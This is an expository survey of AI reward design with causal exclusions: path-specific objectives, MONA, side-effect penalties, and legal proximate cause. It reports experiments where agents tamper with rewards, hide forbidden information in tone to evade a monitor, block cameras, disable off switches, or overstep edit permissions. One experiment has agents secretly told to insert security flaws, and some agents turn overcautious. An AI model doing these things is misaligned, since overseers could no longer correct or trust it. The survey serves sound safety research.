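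The calculation needs more than experimental data once it covers several steps. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user more loyal, which is allowed, and loyal users then read more posts, which changes their tastes. The objective requires the reward in a world where loyalty rose but tastes developed as if it had not. No experiment can give loyalty both values at once. A simulator can compute this reward by running the same episode twice with the same random events and combining the results. Outside a simulator, designers have to approximate Z(ā). A poor approximation can make the agent's choices worse, but it still gives the agent no incentive to control Z, provided the estimate does not depend on the agent's action.

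### The choice of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state:

| Baseline | Value used for the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What would have happened under a trusted default policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State | What a rule predicts from the state's current value | Designers know how the state tends to change naturally |
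| Fixed | The current value | The state is unlikely to change much |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as rules of thumb. If designers instead use the values that the agent's own policy would produce, the result is ordinary training, which gives the agent an incentive to control the delicate state.

The but-for test requires a similar choice, since someone has to decide what replaces the defendant's act. But designers choose the baseline before the agent acts, when nobody yet knows which choice would favour whom.

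### An experiment with a blocked path

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a very simple world, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. The experimenters also kept a corrected score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts 11 for pushing.

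| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the short way only if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

With the fixed baseline, the agent evaluates each plan as if the person will stay in place. Under that assumption, pushing doesn't open the short way, so the long way scores best even if the agent has no information about the penalty of 11.

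The agent with random actions sometimes pushes the person by accident. The person's current position is then "in the river", so the baseline changes too, and the agent takes the short way and gets 10. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what people want, because the harm has already happened and the long way would not undo it. But under a clause that said "10 for the short way, unless pushing someone cleared it", the agent would get nothing here. The path-specific objective removes the motive to push, but still lets the agent benefit from a push that has already happened. It is therefore a better fit for a designer who wants to prevent pushing than for one who thinks nobody should gain from it.

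### An experiment with recommendations

The second experiment simulated content recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks recommended articles and earned a reward of 1 for each click. Users became more loyal when they clicked, and more interested in the topics they saw. Every 10 steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, since it seems fine to win loyalty through good service. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that determined which networks survived.

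Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

But users' preferences still drifted. Even a network that recommended articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. An accurate network shows users the same topics more often, so it changes their preferences faster even if it gains nothing from the change.

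The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to change it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, but note that the content some users find most interesting might happen to radicalise them. Designers can show that a state is unstable by finding one harmful example, but they have no general way to prove that it is stable.

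So under a carve-out clause, an agent can still produce an outcome by the excluded route even if it has no incentive to. If a sales agent learns phrases that sell well and some of them mislead customers, those customers lose money whether or not the agent gained from misleading them. Anyone who wants to cancel the resulting profit would still have to trace its causes.

### Protecting the reward itself

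Several earlier proposals are special cases of the path-specific objective. In many of them, the delicate state is the mechanism that produces the agent's reward.

Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering includes a small grid world in which the designers want an agent to collect diamonds. The agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but visiting the user corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary agent makes both rewarding and collects both. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the agent by a counterfactual reward function, the one it would have had under a safe policy, such as going straight to the user and staying there. That function rewards diamonds, and the agent can't change what would have happened under the safe policy. The agent may still have an incentive to find out what that function would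 have been, which could be a problem if, for example, it interrogated the user by force.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes decoupled approval, which separates the action the agent takes from the action a supervisor rates. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, and training uses only that feedback. Suppose pressing a button adds 100 to every rating. The extra 100 goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average pressing the button gains no advantage. In a 3D simulation, ordinary agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents did not and still performed well. The proof that decoupling removes the incentive to tamper requires tampering to affect all ratings equally, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge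 that many realistic kinds do not. For example, the proof would not cover an agent that persuaded its supervisor to approve of button-pressing in particular.

### Indifference to an event

Some exclusions concern an event rather than a causal route. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes ways to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event.

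In their example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at the door, and later serves drinks to people who wear them. Half the people who arrive are adults, and judging age by appearance is right two times in three. The robot loses 1 point for asking to see someone's ID. A human checks 1% of people, and the robot loses 1 point if it made a mistake. At the bar, it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without one. The robot can expect about 0.5 points per person if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult, but 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so the drinks reward encourages it to ignore age at the door.

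One solution is to give the robot a corrective reward when it moves from the door to the bar. The correction adds its door score and subtracts the score it can now expect at the bar. An unearned wristband raises the expected bar score by 1 and lowers the correction by 1, so the robot gains nothing from handing it out. The robot therefore checks ages as if only the door score mattered, then serves drinks as if only the bar score did.

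A weakness of the correction is that the robot would also lose nothing by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full bar score, which should make the correction more stable.

They also analyse a reward that closely resembles a carve-out clause. The agent gets a constant reward if an event Z occurs and the normal reward otherwise. If the agent can't affect the probability of Z, it behaves exactly like an agent that gets the normal reward and believes Z is impossible, because its choices affect its reward only when Z doesn't occur.

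A delivery agent that gets a flat payment on storm days would therefore have no reason to interfere with the weather, but also no reason to send parcels early when the forecast is bad. The result doesn't apply to the exclusion "unless the storm caused the lateness", because the agent's departure time helps determine whether the storm causes the lateness, even though the agent can't affect whether there is a storm.

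### Drawing the diagram

All of these methods require someone to decide which variables exist, how they affect each other and which are off limits. Everitt and colleagues note that designers already know part of this structure because they built the agent and its objective. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to divide the world into variables, to observe states such as beliefs, and to decide what is delicate. They regard the last of these as a moral question.

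A clause against fraud shows how hard it can be to separate permitted causal routes from forbidden ones. Fraud and honest advertising both work by changing what customers believe. If a designer treated those beliefs as delicate, the agent would get no credit for truthfully telling customers that a product had improved. To exclude only false beliefs, the designer would need a variable for whether each belief is true, and some way to measure it.

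Language models might do some of this work. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has an agent draw a causal influence diagram of its task, use it to guide its actions, and revise it as it learns more. People can inspect the diagram. However, the agent decides which causal routes its own restrictions cover, and the method guides its reasoning without changing what training rewards.

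### Language-model agents

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) suggests that the simplest way to give a language model an exclusion, writing it into the prompt, isn't enough. The study varied the incentives that models faced in six tasks. Models responded when the incentive was part of the task's structure, such as an expected penalty subtracted from the payoff in a bargaining game. As the researchers had predicted, the incentive had little effect in an inbox-sorting task where the prompt merely mentioned it.

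The main attempt to build an exclusion into training for such models is Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent can therefore follow long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is good. By the directed-path rule, a MONA agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards. Designers don't have to identify a delicate state, because the method cuts every route through the future.

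One of their experiments closely resembles a carve-out clause. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed invented loan applications and had to judge them without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. In this data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could earn much more reward by cheating.

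Both training methods used the same rewards and almost never triggered the monitor. But with ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant, whose loan it was supposed to accept, than for an English one. The researchers confirmed this with a version of the but-for test, changing only the nationality in the application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model still scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

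The MONA result is good evidence for handling exclusions in training, because a monitor that checked for the forbidden means detected nothing wrong. MONA worked because the later decision did not affect the reward for the rewritten text. But the task had only two steps, and the researchers knew exactly where the forbidden information could pass.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on real results. In one variant, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each rewritten text, and the agent received credit based on how good that decision was. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out, which rules out many convenient ways of automating the feedback.

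MONA also prevented cheating in a grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can block a camera and be rewarded for two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original team's data that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best agent trained this way did not cheat either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. These short trial runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task has had little opportunity to learn to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

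Restricting an agent to plans that an overseer understands keeps it from learning excellent strategies that nobody can follow, as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in Go that experts first took for a blunder. In January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised better monitoring first, though they expected monitoring to become insufficient as systems improved. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that hard-codes the answers to its tests.

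These guarantees concern what the training objective rewards, and a trained model may have learned to pursue something else. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that reports what it believes and one that reports what its evaluators would accept can give identical answers throughout training, then differ on questions that the evaluators can't check. The theorem doesn't cover forbidden means, but the same difficulty seems likely to arise there. An agent that never uses a customer's false beliefs and one that avoids using them only in situations like those in training could earn the same path-specific score.

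## The case for penalising only the side effects an agent caused

Unlike a path-specific objective, a side-effect penalty gives an agent a reason to avoid doing damage. It reduces the agent's reward for the changes it makes beyond its task, so an agent that breaks a vase on the way to the door loses reward even if nobody thought to mention vases.

A side-effect penalty should apply to each change unless something other than the agent caused it, because an agent penalised for every change would have a reason to stop other people from changing anything. The penalty therefore measures the difference between the actual world and a baseline, usually a world in which the agent did nothing. Storm damage occurs in both worlds, so the agent is not penalised for it.

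The approach is attractive because it is general. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that an AI told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet, and that a list of prohibitions has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. A penalty on large changes of any kind would cover harms that nobody had listed, and it wouldn't require a list of outside causes either.

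### The formula

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

total reward = r − λ · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and λ is a weight the designer chooses.

A weighted penalty still allows the agent to do necessary damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that could save a little time by walking into a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose either breakage carries a penalty of 1, the shortcut earns a reward of 0.1 and the omelette earns 10. The first agent walks round the vase, and the second still makes the omelette, which a ban on all irreversible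 changes would have prevented.

### Measuring the change

The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting back from s to s′. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing its penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, which measures how much of the range of possible states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, can fall as the number of steps increases, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. Then:

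d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0)

For example, suppose the state of a room depends only on which of its vases are intact, and ignore the number of steps. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, so d = 1/2. Breaking two gives 3/4, and breaking k gives 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty grows with the damage, but the tenth vase adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help.

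Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner and colleagues developed from relative reachability, looks at how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. If V_g(x) is the most reward the agent could get for goal g starting from state x, then:

d(s, s′) = average over goals g of |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

With ten vases and a separate goal for keeping each one intact, every broken vase adds 1/10 to the penalty. Because the penalty uses absolute values, the agent is also penalised for becoming better able to pursue the goals. In a test with a do-nothing baseline, an agent that could disable its own off switch did so under versions of both measures that counted only losses, but not under versions that also counted gains.

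A measure of change does not by itself distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe an AI that realises its actions will slightly shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing all humans would be trivial in comparison. Designers can avoid such results by choosing the goals g carefully, but then they have to specify some of the values that the penalty was meant to let them omit.

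### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines which changes count as the agent's. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares.

In one test, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In another, the belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent's task is simply to walk to another square. With relative reachability as the measure, and with distant states counting for less, the agents behaved as follows:

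| Baseline | World used for comparison | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Takes the sushi off the belt | Keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction since the start | The agent never did anything | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Inaction at each step | The agent did nothing instead of its latest action | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe |

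The starting-state baseline has no exception for outside causes. If the customer eats the sushi, that is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent is penalised unless it takes the sushi away first. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

Suppose the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi both in the baseline and in reality, so the agent is not penalised. But the vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that saves it is penalised at every later step for the difference between an intact vase and a broken one. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back. Undoing its own earlier effects to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting.

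Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes the agent's motive for offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent is penalised for the change only once. But this baseline misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase has not yet broken, and by the time it does, the baseline includes the break. The designer therefore has to use inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows from the action and from inaction, with the agent doing nothing afterwards in either case, and compare the results. Lindner and colleagues illustrate a fault in these rollouts with an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent can do nothing after the jump, so it cannot prepare to land.

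These early experiments show clearly which incentives each baseline creates, but they are weak evidence of how the penalty would work in practice. The researchers tried eight values of the weight and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences. A designer who had such a measure could train the agent on it directly. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and they calculated reachability between pairs of states, which is not feasible in larger worlds.

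### When people want an agent to undo its effects

Some offsetting is useful. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, when the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the baseline is inaction at each step, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

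Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of offsetting by how the effect relates to the task. People want the agent to undo the effects of the open door, which was only a means of getting to the shop, but to leave the vase on the belt intact, because that was the purpose of the task. In a causal graph, the effects to preserve are those downstream of the goal. A baseline could stop the agent from interfering with these effects and let it undo everything else, but someone would first have to draw the graph. The method also needs a task with a clear goal state, and in many tasks the agent earns reward bit by bit.

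Another solution is to keep comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. An agent rewarded for every moment the vase is intact will not put it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggested this in 2020. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects. An agent that is still rewarded after finishing the task also has a reason to avoid shutdown.

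Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise, in which the agent compares whole plans over a short period with doing nothing for that period. It would then have a reason to close the door behind it, but not to reverse something it did long ago that people may have relied on since.

### Doing nothing as the standard

All the do-nothing baselines apply the but-for test to the agent's actions, so they inherit its problem with overtaken causes. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would crash the car. The agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In the same way, the delivery agent that mislaid a parcel all day was excused because of the storm.

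Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, but it is hard to define a baseline like this in a way that works for every task. Lindner and colleagues consider choosing a safe baseline an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

A do-nothing baseline also never penalises omissions. An agent that does nothing matches the baseline, so a robot gardener that lets the flowers die receives no penalty. There is no need to explain why the gardener is responsible and the Queen, who didn't water them either, is not, because the baseline holds neither responsible. The task reward therefore has to cover whatever the agent was supposed to do.

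### Chance

The but-for test also makes agents responsible for accidents nobody could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins. The breakfast decided the election, but they don't think it should count as high impact, since many other minor events could have done the same.

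They therefore compare probabilities. In their scheme, the AI switches on only if a signal gets through a wire, and there is a tiny chance that the signal fails. The designers choose a huge number of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible set of values for all these facts, the penalty is the largest difference, over all V, between two probabilities:

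R = max over V of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|

If the AI can't predict how breakfast will affect the vote, making breakfast hardly changes these probabilities. Of the ways to cause a forest fire that Turner lists, this approach would exempt the butterfly effect but still penalise deliberate persuasion. But Lindner and colleagues note that a highly capable agent in a chaotic world would foresee so many effects from ordinary actions that it might do nothing.

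Probabilities can also be too coarse. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want an agent to let the vase break when the person would have knocked it over anyway, and to avoid breaking it otherwise. To do this, the agent has to compare its action with what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than with an average over all occasions. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do that outside a simulator.

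Their 2020 study also defined interference exactly. Suppose the task reward is set to zero, so that the agent is rewarded only for avoiding side effects. If any policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. They proved that their own method, which rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, creates no such incentive in environments without randomness. A version that used a small neural network still caused some side effects, averaging about one per episode in the hardest puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

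### Clinginess and scapegoating

So far, other people have behaved the same way whatever the agent does. In 2018, Turner considered what happens when they react to it.

Suppose an agent moves a vase, which makes it possible for a person to break it, and the person chooses to do so. The vase would be intact if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised. It is also penalised for almost anything else that people do in response to it. The safest policy for the agent is then to restrain everyone whose reactions might lead to a penalty. Turner calls an agent "clingy" when it prevents other people's effects as well as its own.

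To remove this incentive, Turner constructs a comparison that charges the machine for its own effects but not for other people's choices. The construction in *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* has four stages:

1. If the machine makes only one choice, compare acting with doing nothing.
2. If people can watch the machine and respond, keep their responses the same in the do-nothing world, as if they had seen the machine carry out its plan. Their choices then appear in both worlds and cancel out.
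3. If the machine's actions affect what people are able to do, make the comparison turn by turn. One simulation follows the plan up to and including the current turn, and the other stops one turn earlier. In both, people respond only to what the machine did before the current turn.
4. Charge only for effects that also occur in the actual outcome. Otherwise, a machine that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would pay for breaking it.

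The third stage deals with the moved vase. With only the second stage, the person would try to break the vase in a world where the machine had never moved it, and would fail. Because the vase would survive in that world, the machine would be penalised for the person's decision. With the turn-by-turn comparison, the person has not yet reacted in either simulation when the machine moves the vase. By the next turn, the vase has moved in both simulations and the person breaks it in both, so the machine is penalised only for moving it.

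The fourth stage requires an effect to match the actual one in timing, manner and the objects involved. This also limits the excuse that something would have happened anyway. If an asteroid is about to destroy a city, a machine that destroys it a day earlier is still penalised. Describing the parcel's lateness by its exact arrival time has the same purpose.

Turner makes very strong assumptions. The machine has to identify every relevant agent, predict them and the rest of the world perfectly, and work out what they would have done in other circumstances. It also needs a good way of dividing the world into objects and measuring changes to them.

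Even with these assumptions, the construction creates a new problem, scapegoating. A machine that isn't penalised for other people's choices can get them to do the damage, for example by threatening them. Excusing the machine for what people do is safe only if it can't corrupt them. Turner thinks a machine with good goals would behave well under this rule, but such a machine needs a penalty much less.

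Turner therefore saw a trade-off. An agent penalised for everything that follows from its acts has a reason to take away other people's freedom, but if it is not penalised for the effects of their choices, it has a reason to use those choices. Avoiding both problems would require a way to distinguish a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action is followed by someone's free decision to break it. In both cases, a person's choice follows from the machine's action. Turner doubted that any concise rule could separate the two cases without difficult value judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable, though this was a tentative conclusion after a short time on the problem. Turner guessed that a better solution might use something like the Shapley value, which divides a joint result among its contributors according to how much each adds on average.

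A commenter on Turner's post considers a stricter penalty, which would apply whenever the world changed at any moment in a way it wouldn't have if the agent had done nothing. This might prevent manipulation, but it would lock the world into one particular history, which the commenter calls "a different kind of clinginess".

An agent's scapegoat can be another machine as well as a human. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself is able to do. Naiff and Goel report that an agent penalised for gaining abilities can build a second agent and let that one gain them. Building a second agent doesn't help the first avoid a penalty for losing abilities.

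### Deliberate loopholes

A low-impact AI would be useless if it had no impact at all, so Armstrong and Levinstein add exceptions that allow chosen effects. These are carve-out clauses too, but they exempt good effects produced in a way the designers have approved.

The simplest version exempts the AI's messages from the penalty. A random generator sends a message whenever the AI is off, and the penalty compares only worlds in which the same message was sent. The AI is then penalised for the effects of anything else it does, but not for the effects of its message, which can still be dangerous.

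A second loophole exempts success that looks like a lucky guess. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a year later its owners announce that the advice was good if that stock did best. If the AI is off, they choose a stock at random and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the same announcement. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make that announcement, so the AI can make its owners rich without penalty.

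The third divides a task between two AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if someone enters the right x- and y-coordinates. One AI, Alice, works out x and considers only worlds in which the other AI, Bob, is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right x-coordinate has almost no impact. Bob does the same for y. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid and neither receives a penalty.

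The deflection needed both coordinates, so each AI is a but-for cause of it, yet the penalty applies to neither. That is intended here, but it also shows how a group of agents could cause great harm while each had a low impact by its own measure. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this risk and suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they say this patches one problem and doesn't guarantee that there are no others. The laser scheme also fails if the AIs are robots that can meet, because each would then see that its assumption about the other is false.

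### Setting the weight automatically

Designers also have to choose λ. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range might be very narrow or might not exist, in which case lowering λ by a single step could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

For years, researchers tested these penalties mostly in simple worlds, partly because the measures require an observable state of the world, as Osogami (2025) notes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, with a method that adjusts λ automatically.

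At each step, the agent gives each possible action a a score U(a) for how useful it is. A group of overseers, which can be weaker language models, also score each action and a cautious default action a₀. If overseer i gives action a the score qᵢ(a), the penalty is:

d(a) = sum over overseers i of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λ · d(a). After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss from that step, α is the acceptable average loss, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. If η and α are both 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.01.

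Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually settles at or below α, whatever situations arise. They assume that the default action never causes a loss and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. The results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

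| Agent | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the default action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

A moderate target reduced reward only slightly in this game. The loss in performance was larger in a programming test with 300 real software issues, where the researchers secretly told the agent to put a security flaw in its most thorough solution about half the time. With a target of 5%, the share of flawed solutions it submitted fell from 55.0% to 5.0%. But the share of issues it solved also fell, from 29.0% to 14.3%, little better than the 12.0% from always submitting the least thorough solution.

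In this version, the penalty depends only on how differently the overseers rate an action and the default, and no longer tries to measure what the agent caused. The exception for outside causes is now part of the loss, which in the games counts only violations beyond those of the least bad option, so an agent incurs no loss for choosing that option when every option is bad. The method also requires someone to observe violations as they occur, although it can tolerate some noise and delay. Overman and Bayati consider it less suitable for very rare catastrophes because it controls an average rate.

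### Favours between agents

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that worked in pairs. Each pair shared a code repository but had separate tasks and no shared reward. Each agent could edit only its own files, and a reviewer handled requests to change anyone else's. When the reviewer stopped responding, agents began to edit their own files as a favour to their partners without being told to. Across four models, 58.8% of runs included at least one favour.

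Many of these favours broke software belonging to teams that were not present. The result resembles scapegoating, though no agent threatened or manipulated another. One agent needed a change it could not make, and its partner made it, sometimes without a direct request. Penalising each agent only for its own edits would have left out the first agent's part in the harm.

The researchers instead penalised both agents 10 points for every failed test of an absent team's software, whoever had made the change. This removes the need to determine who caused the failure, and an agent gains nothing by getting its partner to do the damage. It also gives each agent a reason to restrain the other, as Turner's argument predicts for agents penalised for what others do.

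They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on 200 tasks in which the obvious favour would do harm but a safe alternative existed. They also tried giving the agents feedback about earlier failures, with no penalty. The last column of the table multiplies the other two:

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
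| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Feedback that lists the changed files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Feedback that identifies the exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, mostly by making favours safer. Harmless favours rose from about 43% of tasks to 54%. For example, without the penalty, one agent changed a shared function in a way that affected every team, but under the penalty it added an optional setting that left the other teams' results unchanged. Some agents became too cautious. In one task, an agent made a safe change without the penalty, but under it only endorsed the change and left it for the absent reviewer.

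It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty itself, because the penalised agents also saw a record of the points they had lost. Feedback with no points at stake reduced the share of harmful favours by a similar amount.

To find the exact cause for the feedback, the researchers restored one changed item, left everything else as it was, and reran the failed test. This was an experimental form of the but-for test. They measured harm similarly, by reversing only the favour and checking whether the absent team's software worked again.

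Two simpler measures, tested in separate runs, each eliminated favours. The first was to instruct the agent to make only the changes its own task needed, but the partner's task then failed because the reviewer was still absent. The second was to keep the reviewer available, and 93% of the tasks that needed a change to someone else's file then succeeded.

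## The case for deciding causes afterwards, as courts do

Exact definitions, path-specific objectives and side-effect penalties all require designers to work out in advance which causes count. Courts enforce causal rules without doing this. Lawyers have argued about proximate cause since at least 1630, when a maxim by Francis Bacon on the subject was published, and Swisher (2007), in *Causation Requirements in Tort and Insurance Law Practice*, quotes a Virginia court that called it "difficult to define and almost impossible to explain". Judges still decide the cases, and the losers pay. Perhaps an exclusion for an AI agent could also be enforced without an agreed theory of causation, as long as there is a judge and a procedure that reaches a verdict even when the evidence is poor.

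A judge can also deal with events that the drafter never considered. If a strike closes the depot and the delivery contract's causal model leaves out strikes, a program cannot determine whether the exclusion applies, but a court would hear both sides and decide. The second *Restatement* of tort law treats this as the only option for some questions. It says it is "impossible to state any definite rules" for when a result is too extraordinary to count, and leaves the matter to the court's judgment after the event.

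### Two stages of causation

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove causation in two stages. For the first, cause in fact, courts generally use the but-for test. When two causes were each enough to produce the harm, most American states treat both as causes under the "substantial factor" rule. The delivery agent's two-hour delay would therefore count as a cause, even though the storm would have made the parcel late anyway. In California, even a small contribution can count, because the state's Supreme Court excludes only negligible or theoretical ones.

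The second stage is proximate cause, which excludes most of the causes that pass the first stage. A 2005 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result grows up and commits a murder. The victim would have lived if the doctor had prescribed properly, but no court would hold the doctor responsible for the death. Judges use several specific tests to decide where responsibility ends.

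### Foreseeability

In *Re Polemis* (1921), a workman carelessly let a plank fall into a ship's hold, where a spark ignited petrol vapour. An English court held the defendant liable because the fire followed directly from the carelessness, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. *The Wagon Mound* (1961) replaced this test. Furnace oil had leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour and caught fire, and the court held that a direct consequence also had to be foreseeable. The ship's operators were not liable because they could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

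A few years later, the owners of other property damaged in the same fire sued. In the first case, the court had found the fire unforeseeable. This time it found that the ship's engineer should have foreseen it, because the parties had proved different things.

The answer also depends on how precisely the court describes the harm. In a Mississippi case from 1949, an employee was cleaning a machine with petrol near a gas heater with an open flame. A rat ran out from under the machine, caught fire from the heater, and ran back under the machine, which exploded. The court held the employer liable because an explosion was a foreseeable type of harm, even if nobody could have foreseen the rat.

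Courts sometimes describe the harm more specifically. When the city of Richmond failed to shut off a leaking gas supply, a maintenance man looked for the leak with a cigarette lighter and caused an explosion. Virginia's Supreme Court found this so extraordinary that it held the city not liable. Swisher points out that a lawyer could argue just as well that gas leaks can be expected to cause explosions. He advises claimants' lawyers to emphasise the general type of harm and defence lawyers to emphasise the peculiar way it happened.

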